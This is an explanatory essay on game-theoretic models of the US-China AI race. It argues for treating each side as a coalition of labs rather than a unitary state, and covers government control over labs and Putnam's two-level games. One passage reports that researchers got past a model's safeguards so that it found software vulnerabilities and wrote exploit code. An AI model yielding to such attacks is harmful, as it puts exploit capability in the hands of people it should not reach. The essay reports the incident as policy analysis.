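# AI races as games between coalitions of firms rather than unitary states

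## What does it mean to model an AI race as a contest between groups of firms?

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. People use the phrase for both the rivalry between the United States and China and the rivalry between labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Chinese side. The worry about both rivalries is that a developer that fears losing will sacrifice safety for speed by testing less and releasing sooner.

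Most game-theoretic accounts of US-China competition model the rivalry between the two countries but leave out the rivalry among firms within each. They use a unitary-state model, in which each country is one player with one set of preferences and full control of its firms. The alternative is to model each side as a group of labs, suppliers and political allies that share some goals and fight over others, since companies do most of the AI development. The choice of model matters most when asking whether anyone can slow down. A government's promise to slow down binds its firms in the unitary-state model, but in the alternative someone still has to make the firms keep it.

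### Two standard games

The handbook chapter *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* defines a game as any situation in which the choices of two or more actors are interrelated. Those actors are the players. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The outcome can still be bad for every player.

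The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad one. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates it with two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that alone has them can take 2 from the other. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff.

| | Country 2 refrains | Country 2 builds |
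|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Country 1 builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each country scores one point more by building than by refraining, whatever the other does. So both build and score −1, when both would have scored 0 if neither had built.

In a stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3 and a rabbit is worth 1.

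| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Hunter 1: rabbit** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbit, and the first is better for everyone. A hunter has no reason to cheat a partner who joins the stag hunt, but the partner might not join. With these numbers, hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the chance that the other will join is above one in three. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that competition between the United States and China looks more like this game than like a race, and that preventing mutual mistakes is part of what the two countries would gain by cooperating.

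Which game applies depends on how dangerous the technology is. In the nuclear essay's model of AI, both sides get 0 if neither builds. A side that builds alone wins W, unless it loses control of its system, in which case everyone loses D. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of losing control is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that threshold is 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

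### Countries as players

A more detailed version of this argument comes from RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating means moving resources away from reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both take the same path, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

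Accelerating alone therefore brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If, for illustration, A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, a country gets 6 when both stay on the baseline, 7 when it accelerates alone, 5 when both accelerate and 3 when only its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, the same outcomes are worth 6, 5, 3 and 1, which makes the game a stag hunt (the RAND paper uses the broader term "coordination game").

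Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives in some unpredictable round. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach, and this threat can keep both at the baseline. It works only if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, careful development leaves both countries better off in the meantime than accelerating together would, and each country can detect a breach.

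In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) again models the United States and China as the players but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might yield, then repeated play, then preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play could lead to cooperation in the earlier report, but in Root's model it works against cooperation. Only cumulative risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, could create conditions for cooperation.

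*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work, could serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, it faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, but more slowly and without that risk. The better choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win.

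Roussel and colleagues calculate thresholds for two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, both pause whatever the rival does. Between these thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, in which both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes and the result depends on trust. Shrinking the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the first threshold from about 1.6 to about 0.8. When one state has a clear lead, it can pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be rational for both states, and that the range of conditions allowing one currently looks limited but is widening as fear of losing control rises.

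Martin and Kelly still used this approach in November 2026, when *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* presented mutual restraint on frontier AI as the rational choice for each state.

### What these models take for granted

These authors disagree about which game the two countries are playing, but they all treat countries as the players. That choice involves three assumptions.

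*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country as having a single set of preferences that represents everyone who lives there. Each of the two economies in the model maximises its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's.

In the model, each country also has full control over its firms. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out what individual firms do and assume that companies follow priorities set by countries. This fits awkwardly with their introduction, which opens with technology companies racing and cites Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urging the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks. The model doesn't represent companies separately, and they come up again only in a list of possible extensions.

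The last assumption is that the country as a whole receives the prize and bears the risk. A, B and c are national totals, and nothing in the model depends on who inside the country gains or loses.

Modellers who treat states as unitary actors do not believe this assumption literally. *Towards an Alternative Image of the State* (2019) recounts that Kenneth Waltz, among the most influential theorists of international politics, conceded that states "are in fact not unitary purposive actors". In Liberty Matters' *How Should the State be Modeled?* (2015), the political economist Anthony de Jasay set out two ways to regard a state. One can treat it as a machine with no ends of its own and explain its movements through the people who control it. Or one can merge the machine with those people and treat the whole as if it had a will and a single hierarchy of ends. Modellers take the second approach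 as a shortcut because it makes their models clearer. Two players with two choices each produce four outcomes, which a reader can check by hand. Roussel and colleagues admit that policy comes from many people playing "nested games" inside each nation, with American elections as their example, but warn that every added complication can make a model harder to understand.

Treating a country as a single player is harmless in some cases. If every important group in the country ranks the options the same way, it makes no difference which of them decides. If a government runs a single national project, it has almost complete control. A government can also sabotage a foreign data centre with its own agencies, so Root's model loses less by ignoring firms than a model of the pace of research, which labs largely set for themselves. Governments can stop some of what firms do, but the power to withdraw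 a product is narrower than the power to direct the research behind it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how Washington's intervention took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

Treating a state as a single actor is a problem when a model's conclusion depends on whose preferences count. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, citing open letters from researchers, a statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, opinion polls and government actions. These reflect the views of different people with different amounts of power, but the model uses only one number per state. The stag-hunt essay similarly draws conclusions about the feasibility of cooperation with China largely from what lab chiefs have said about the risk of disaster.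 A unitary-state model cannot examine whether a lab chief's fears ever become state policy.

### Firms as players

A coalition of firms is the set of labs, suppliers and political allies on one national side that share some interests and compete over others. Replacing countries with coalitions changes the model in four ways.

Several labs now decide how fast to develop AI, alongside officials who can fund, permit or forbid the work. Together, they may have no consistent ranking of their options. For example, of three equally strong blocs, one might prefer racing, then negotiating, then pausing; another negotiating, then pausing, then racing; and the third pausing, then racing, then negotiating. Majorities would then favour racing over negotiating, negotiating over pausing, and pausing over racing, so there would be no single national preference to put in a payoff table. A government bargaining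 abroad would still have to find terms that enough of these blocs would accept.

The firm that wins an AI race gets most of the gains. OpenAI therefore loses if either Anthropic or DeepSeek wins, though perhaps not equally badly. This means an American lab may speed up in response to a domestic competitor even when China is making no progress. Models of nested contests account for this by having firms compete at home and abroad at the same time.

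The risk, by contrast, spreads well beyond the lab that creates it. In the RAND example with c = 3, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone and loses 3, so it prefers the baseline as long as its rival keeps to it. If one of its labs faced the same odds but collected half the national gain and bore a tenth of the national loss, it would gain 1, lose 0.3, and accelerate. The lab would not be in a stag hunt even though its country is. These shares are invented, and the gap between the lab's incentives and the country's narrows as the imagined disaster gets worse, because a catastrophe that kills everyone kills shareholders too. Even then, a lab chief may weigh things differently from an official. In the comments on the stag-hunt essay, one reader pointed out that for an individual, fast progress could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, and a reply allowed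 that lab chiefs, unlike government officials, might well take this into account.

Finally, there are more players who could break an agreement. In the two-person stag hunt, each hunter needed better than a one-in-three chance that the other would join. If the hunt needs six hunters, who decide independently and still receive 3 each from success, the stag is worth pursuing only if each of the other five is more than about 80% likely to join. A pause among six labs therefore needs far more mutual confidence than a pause between two governments, even if every lab would like the pause to succeed.

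A model of rival coalitions needs to represent both countries and firms, since the labs in each country compete with one another but belong to the same side. Changing the players from states to firms is not enough. The stag-hunt essay applies one payoff table both to the United States and China and to Anthropic and OpenAI, and in either case the game has two players on a single level. Some recent work does focus on firms, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which firms' research creates a common risk of disaster.

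How tightly firms are bound to their side varies. In formal game theory, a coalition usually means a group of players who can enforce agreements among themselves. In everyday politics the word is used more loosely, and most industries are coalitions only in this looser sense. Labs may lobby together for cheap electricity or against a regulation they all dislike, while each remains free to set its own pace. A lab that breaks a promise to go slowly then loses some goodwill but gains a lead. A coalition becomes binding through domestic coordination, an arrangement by agreement or by law under which a country's labs act as one player. The arrangement is binding because a lab that breaks it loses more than it gains. The lab in the example above gained 0.7 by accelerating, so a penalty worth more than 0.7, such as a fine or lost access to chips, would keep it on the baseline.

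A coalition that can bind its members will not necessarily be cautious. A government that can hold every lab to a limit may also be able to merge them into a crash programme. The unitary-state model would then describe that country fairly well, as a state that has chosen to accelerate.

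## How much control do Washington and Beijing have over their AI labs?

Treating a country as one player makes sense if its government can make the labs keep its promises. Washington and Beijing can both stop a lab from releasing a model. Neither is known to have ordered its labs to slow the research behind a model, so their power to do that is untested.

### The American side

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the American industry. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models (those about as capable as any that exist). Nvidia mainly sells chips and competes with AMD and Intel to supply AI processors.

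These companies want different things from Washington. Chipmakers profit from selling to China, and the United States has restricted those sales since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay arguing strongly against the restrictions, puts the cost to chipmakers and their suppliers in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese rivals would use those chips, have supported restrictions. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that Anthropic called for tighter ones during President Trump's summit in China.

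Companies also differ over open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. The three leading labs mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. Nvidia and other technology companies have argued that American leadership also depends on widely used open models, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. This position suits Nvidia's commercial interests, since the company sells chips to whoever runs the models.

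The labs and the White House have partly diverged on state AI laws. Both pushed for a single federal standard, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a plan for the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws as possible targets. But as state safety laws grew more alike, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill requiring safety reports from labs. Meanwhile, political groups aligned with the two companies were funding rival election campaigns.

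Washington's power over its AI labs comes mostly from trade and procurement law. It can require a licence to export chips and withhold government business. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which stops contractors from using its AI in military work. Anthropic had refused to let its AI be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The administration was still defending the label in court that summer.

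### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of federal power over a lab came in June 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April. The White House prepared an executive order in response but abruptly postponed it in late May (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

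The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required agencies to design a voluntary framework. A lab could ask whether a model it was developing counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The lab could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under one clause, the framework did not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

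On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers got around those safeguards and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported in *Redeploying Fable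 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities.

Few officials had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Either way, research by one American company had prompted the government to act against another.

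The legal basis was weak. Commerce regularly uses such letters to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its advisory opinions had said that remote use of cloud software was not one.

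Commerce's best defence may be an argument based on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If outputs can transfer a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model starts to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

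An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but Anthropic had complied immediately and was negotiating. On June 26 Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

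Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Both models returned on July 1. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments, according to Thomas and colleagues. About a week later, OpenAI received approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

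*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October article for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the full case in the Center for American Progress article, arguing that the government now decides which standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. Companies that decline to volunteer do so knowing what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made much the same point to Congress, saying that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if labs did not follow the voluntary path. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

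Unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no published rules. The administration finalised its framework in August but kept it secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Another Just Security article predicted that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. That may be right, but courts have little time to intervene if a lab complies within hours and then negotiates.

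"Licensing" is a fair description of Washington's influence over releases, but it fits research less well. The June letter did not limit the training of new models, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. The letter's most direct effect on research was to cut foreign employees off from the two models.

### The Chinese side

China's main developers include the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and younger labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who is at the Asia Society, counted about ten or twelve Chinese models near the frontier, including one from a food-delivery company.

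Some Chinese AI companies also own stakes in their rivals. Tencent and Alibaba build competing models, but WireScreen (2026) found that Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups known as China's "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Founders still control several labs. Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of Moonshot's Beijing company, and Yan Junjie controls MiniMax through shares with extra votes.

Many of these companies compete by giving their models away. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from one Qwen family in 2024, and Moonshot and Z.ai have moved towards openness, according to Jin and colleagues. Outside developers improve the models, and Graylin put the number of Qwen variants at about 200,000. Open weights also push prices down, because any cloud company with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it. DeepSeek had another reason to make its models cheap to run,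 since American controls kept it from buying the best chips. ByteDance and Tencent, by contrast, keep some or all of their models closed. ByteDance already has a profitable video business and wants to earn money directly from its video models.

Beijing has several ways to control Chinese AI companies. Developers must have a model certified before release, and Graylin said the Cyberspace Administration of China had checked more than 700 models for safety and political messaging. Labs can also be liable for harm their models cause. Staff working on advanced AI at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need permission to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) reported that the restrictions also covered founders and senior executives.

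Beijing also has influence over the labs' funding and ownership. It reportedly plans to make companies such as Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance seek approval before accepting American capital, according to *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, some through several layers of ownership. That stake falls well short of control, but it gives officials another way to influence the company.

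These powers make it plausible that Beijing could simply order its labs to stop. A lab that needs the state's permission to release a product, raise foreign money or send its chief executive abroad has good reason to obey. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that formal rules and official guidance are hard to tell apart in practice, so an order might not need a legal basis.

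But DeepSeek's history suggests that Beijing does not direct the industry closely. According to Graylin, officials did not know or care about the lab until its V3 and R1 models succeeded around the start of 2025. It grew out of a hedge fund that had bought a large cluster of chips and needed a new use for them after the government restricted its style of trading. Officials initially scolded DeepSeek for giving away such a good model, then changed their minds when the world responded well.

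Jin and colleagues show that China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 already promoted open-source software, so Graylin slightly overstates the case in concluding that openness did not begin as a national strategy. The plan set a direction, and companies decided which models to release. ByteDance and Tencent could keep models closed even after openness became official policy.

This shows that a lab's progress does not prove that the state has decided to race, but it does not show that Beijing would fail if it tried to impose a pause. The existing rules are also a poor guide to how well a pause would work, because they mainly govern content and harm to users. Graylin thinks the rules have barely slowed Chinese companies.

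### Chips, rented computers and copied models

Washington has some of the strongest controls over Chinese labs. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. In 2025 Washington also restricted the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Chinese labs are becoming less dependent on these chips. According to Graylin, the food-delivery company trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips.

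A lab can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The Biden administration tried to prevent this with its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. When Mayer Brown analysed the Anthropic letter in June 2026, a bill that would give Commerce explicit power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

Distillation lets a lab benefit from computing power that a rival has used. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of extracting its models' abilities with huge numbers of queries. Blocking distillation requires knowing who is sending the queries, and the June shutdown showed that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

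Closing one route to a restricted AI capability may delay a rival only briefly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a rival that could obtain the capability through distillation, theft, access bought from an intermediary, a comparable foreign release or its own research. Each route succeeds at a constant rate, and the rates add. If four routes each succeed at a rate of 0.25 a year, the average wait is one year, and closing one lengthens it to only 16 months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the routes are independent.

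Published weights are even harder to control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that court rulings have left Washington little room to regulate such models.

American chip controls may even have encouraged open-source AI in China. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied language-model code projects around major US policy events. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for Chinese developers and 0.012 for Americans. The difference is suggestive, but both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls tightened.

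### What each government can order, persuade and see

The table compares the two governments' powers as the events of 2025 and 2026 revealed them.

| Lever | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Can order a withdrawal, on disputed legal grounds; otherwise persuades labs to delay | Can order a lab to wait for certification |
| Training and research | Can persuade labs to share unreleased models; cannot see work they do not disclose | Has strong means of persuasion but no known order to slow down; missed DeepSeek's early progress |
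| Chips | Can order limits on exports to China | Cannot order American companies to sell; can turn to domestic suppliers such as Huawei |
| Staff and investment | Has ordered a lab to keep foreign staff off a model | Can order staff to seek permission to travel; reportedly plans the same for American investment |
| Published weights | Cannot recall them or see every copy | Cannot recall them or see every copy |
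| Distillation | Relies on labs to detect it; cannot see who is behind every account | Has little reason to forbid copying that helps Chinese labs |

The gap in the second row matters most for an agreement to slow down. Under Trump's order, Washington learns about an unfinished model when a lab chooses to tell it. Beijing's certification comes near the end of development. Either government could probably keep a promise to hold back a public release. But to keep a promise to slow research, it would need to know what its labs were training, and a lab can make a lot of progress before it has anything to release.

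## How does the need for domestic approval shape an international deal?

A government that promises to slow AI research needs the cooperation of companies it does not fully control. Negotiators have long faced versions of this problem when treaties needed legislatures to approve them or industries to carry them out. *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the standard account by the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), describes many international negotiations as two-level games, in which each negotiator bargains with foreigners and must also win approval at home.

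### The Bonn summit

Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. Western economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. The Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and both objected that prudent countries should not have to bail out spendthrifts. The Germans complained about how much oil America imported, while Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

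At the summit, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of West Germany's national product. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. Carter committed to lifting price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The three governments later did almost everything they had promised.

Each concession in this deal already had supporters inside the government that made it, but a unitary-state model treats the deal as a trade of concessions between three countries. The economics ministry, the trade unions and officials in Schmidt's own office wanted a stimulus but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry and the banks. Schmidt posed as reluctant while he "let himself be pushed". In Japan, the trade ministry and some business groups used American pressure against the finance ministry. One finance ministry insider attributed the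 outcome to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil.

Putnam concluded that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what foreigners were demanding. He thought those minorities would probably have lost without the summit, though he acknowledged that this is harder to establish.

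By the same logic, a Chinese demand for an American slowdown would be most useful if some American officials and labs already wanted one and were losing the argument. But the governments at Bonn were allies, and foreign pressure is more likely to cause a backlash when it comes from an adversary. Chinese demands might instead weaken the Americans who agreed with them.

### Two tables and a win-set

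In Putnam's picture, each leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, party figures, agencies and interest groups. A sensible move at one table, such as raising energy prices, can be ruinous at the other.

He divides the process into two stages: negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and then people at home decide whether to ratify it. Ratification means any decision, formal or informal, that a country needs to endorse or implement an agreement. A Senate vote counts, and so does trade unions' cooperation with an austerity programme their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. Ratification need not be democratic, as when Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. By this definition, if a pause requires a lab's cooperation, that lab is a ratifier, even if no law gives it a vote.

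A country's win-set is the set of all international agreements that would win approval at home. The people at home can only accept or reject a deal, since any amendment would reopen the talks. Two governments can therefore agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators produced several tentative agreements, but one capital or the other rejected each of them. Putnam thought war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

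### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Domestic groups compare a proposed deal with no deal, rather than with the deal they would have liked. Those who lose little if the talks fail are the hardest to satisfy. A leading AI lab that was confident of winning the race safely would be one example. A lab that expected to fall behind, or that feared a catastrophe, would have more reason to accept imperfect terms.

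Disagreement at home can make a deal harder or easier, depending on what people disagree about. If everyone wants the same thing from the foreign side and differs only over how hard to push, hard-liners make a deal less likely. But if groups want different things, a divided country may be able to accept more deals than a united one. Suppose 45% of voters would accept only deal A, another 45% would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Both deals would then beat no deal by 55 to 45. If 90% would accept only A and the other 10% would accept either, only A could pass.

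American AI companies are divided over export controls. A pause on training that came with looser controls might lose the support of labs that want to keep chips from their Chinese rivals, but gain the support of companies that sell the chips.

Institutions also affect the size of a win-set. The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties shrinks the American win-set. Strong party discipline enlarges a win-set because a leader can count on more votes, and so does any arrangement that frees a leader from domestic pressure.

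A negotiator can also enlarge a win-set with side payments, which are benefits for people whose support is in doubt. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other things, to win their votes for the Panama Canal treaty. A side payment is useful only to the extent that it makes ratification more likely, so Putnam advises negotiators to aim concessions at swing voters. Negotiators seeking a pause would gain nothing from even a large favour to a lab that already supports it, but a small favour to an undecided lab might be enough to get the pause ratified.

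Sometimes only a foreign government can provide what a domestic group wants in return for supporting a deal. At Bonn, some Americans who opposed higher oil prices would accept them in return for more export jobs, but those jobs depended on faster growth abroad, which no bargain within the United States could have delivered. In an AI negotiation, access to Chinese customers would be a similar concession, since no American official can grant it alone.

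Even a deal that would win domestic approval on both sides can fail if a negotiator dislikes it. After the First World War, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France were willing to accept. President Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

### Unwilling or unable to keep a promise

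Most game theory about broken agreements concerns voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but gains by breaking it. Putnam distinguishes this from involuntary defection, in which a government cannot keep its promise because it fails to win ratification at home. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for instance, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change.

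The Bonn negotiators worried more about involuntary defection, where a leader can't win domestic approval for a deal, than about deliberate cheating. West Germany and Japan enacted their measures more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices and nearly two years before his decision took effect. He could therefore have taken the benefits and done nothing, yet the agreement contained no safeguards against this. The other governments did repeatedly ask whether he could get an energy policy past his opponents at home.

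The two kinds of defection need different remedies. A threat to retaliate, like the one in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, can deter a government from cheating, but it cannot help a government that wants to comply and cannot stop a lab. Such a government needs to control its labs better or commit to less in the agreement.

A foreign government may also struggle to tell whether the other side chose to defect. Negotiators have a reason to pass off a deliberate breach as a domestic failure. A government could quietly let a favoured lab keep training and then say it was powerless to intervene.

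If both negotiators knew exactly what each country would ratify, they would not sign a deal that was going to fail. Involuntary defection therefore happens when negotiators are uncertain about what will be ratified. In the model in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993), domestic constraints did not make ratification difficult if negotiators knew them, but ratification could fail if they did not. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida, 1996) formalised the point by showing that incomplete information about domestic actors is central to failed ratification. AI labs are likely to create this uncertainty, because a lab's tolerance for a pause depends on how close it believes it is to a breakthrough, which it has good reason to hide.

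### Can a constraint at home help a negotiator abroad?

A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also improve the terms of any deal reached. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator can gain power from being visibly unable to make concessions, which political scientists call the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

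An invented example shows when this works. Governments A and B are negotiating the length of a matched pause in AI development. If they fail to agree, there is no pause. A's ideal is 6 months and B's is 18. Each judges a pause by its distance from its own ideal, so it accepts any length up to twice that ideal. For A, a 12-month pause is as bad as none. One government makes an offer, and the other takes it or leaves it.

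If A makes the offer, it proposes 6 months and B accepts. If B makes the offer, it proposes 12, the most A will accept. Now suppose A also needs the consent of a pivotal lab, one that can decide whether the agreement is accepted or carried out. The lab's ideal is 2 months, so it accepts up to 4. Either government would now propose 4.

| Whose approval the deal needs | Length if A proposes | Length if B proposes |
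|---|---|---|
| Only the two governments | 6 months | 12 months |
| Also a lab in A with an ideal of 2 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Also a lab in A with an ideal of 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Also a lab in A with an ideal of 0 months | No pause | No pause |
| Also a lab in B with an ideal of 2 months | 4 months | 4 months |

The lab with an ideal of 2 months hurts A when A proposes, because A gets 4 months instead of its ideal of 6. It helps A when B proposes, because A gets 4 months instead of 12, and 4 is closer to 6. If each government is equally likely to make the offer, A ends up an average of 3 months from its ideal without the lab and 2 months with it. A lab with an ideal of 3 months would be better still for A, because A would always get its ideal.

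A lab that is too stubborn destroys the advantage. If the lab wanted only 1 month, A would always end up 4 months from its ideal, which is worse on average than having no lab to satisfy. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found a similar limit in a model of trade policy. Without elections, the Schelling conjecture held only if the legislature was not too hawkish, which in trade means protectionist. When they added an election, which left the executive unsure what the legislature would want, wider divisions in government made ratification more likely to fail and reduced the executive's influence abroad.

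The last row of the table shows another limit. B wants a long pause, so a domestic lab that wants a short one only helps A. A domestic constraint helps a negotiator if it pulls the deal away from the foreign government's position. Labs that want to keep racing could therefore strengthen whichever government wants the shorter pause, even if they are in the other country.

In practice, negotiators on both sides usually face domestic constraints. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a negotiator with a high constraint does better against one with a low or medium constraint than if neither had any. But if the negotiators lack information, the highly constrained one can instead do worse, or delay can leave both worse off than without constraints. A constraint strengthens a negotiator's position only if the other side believes in it, and every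 negotiator has a reason to exaggerate.

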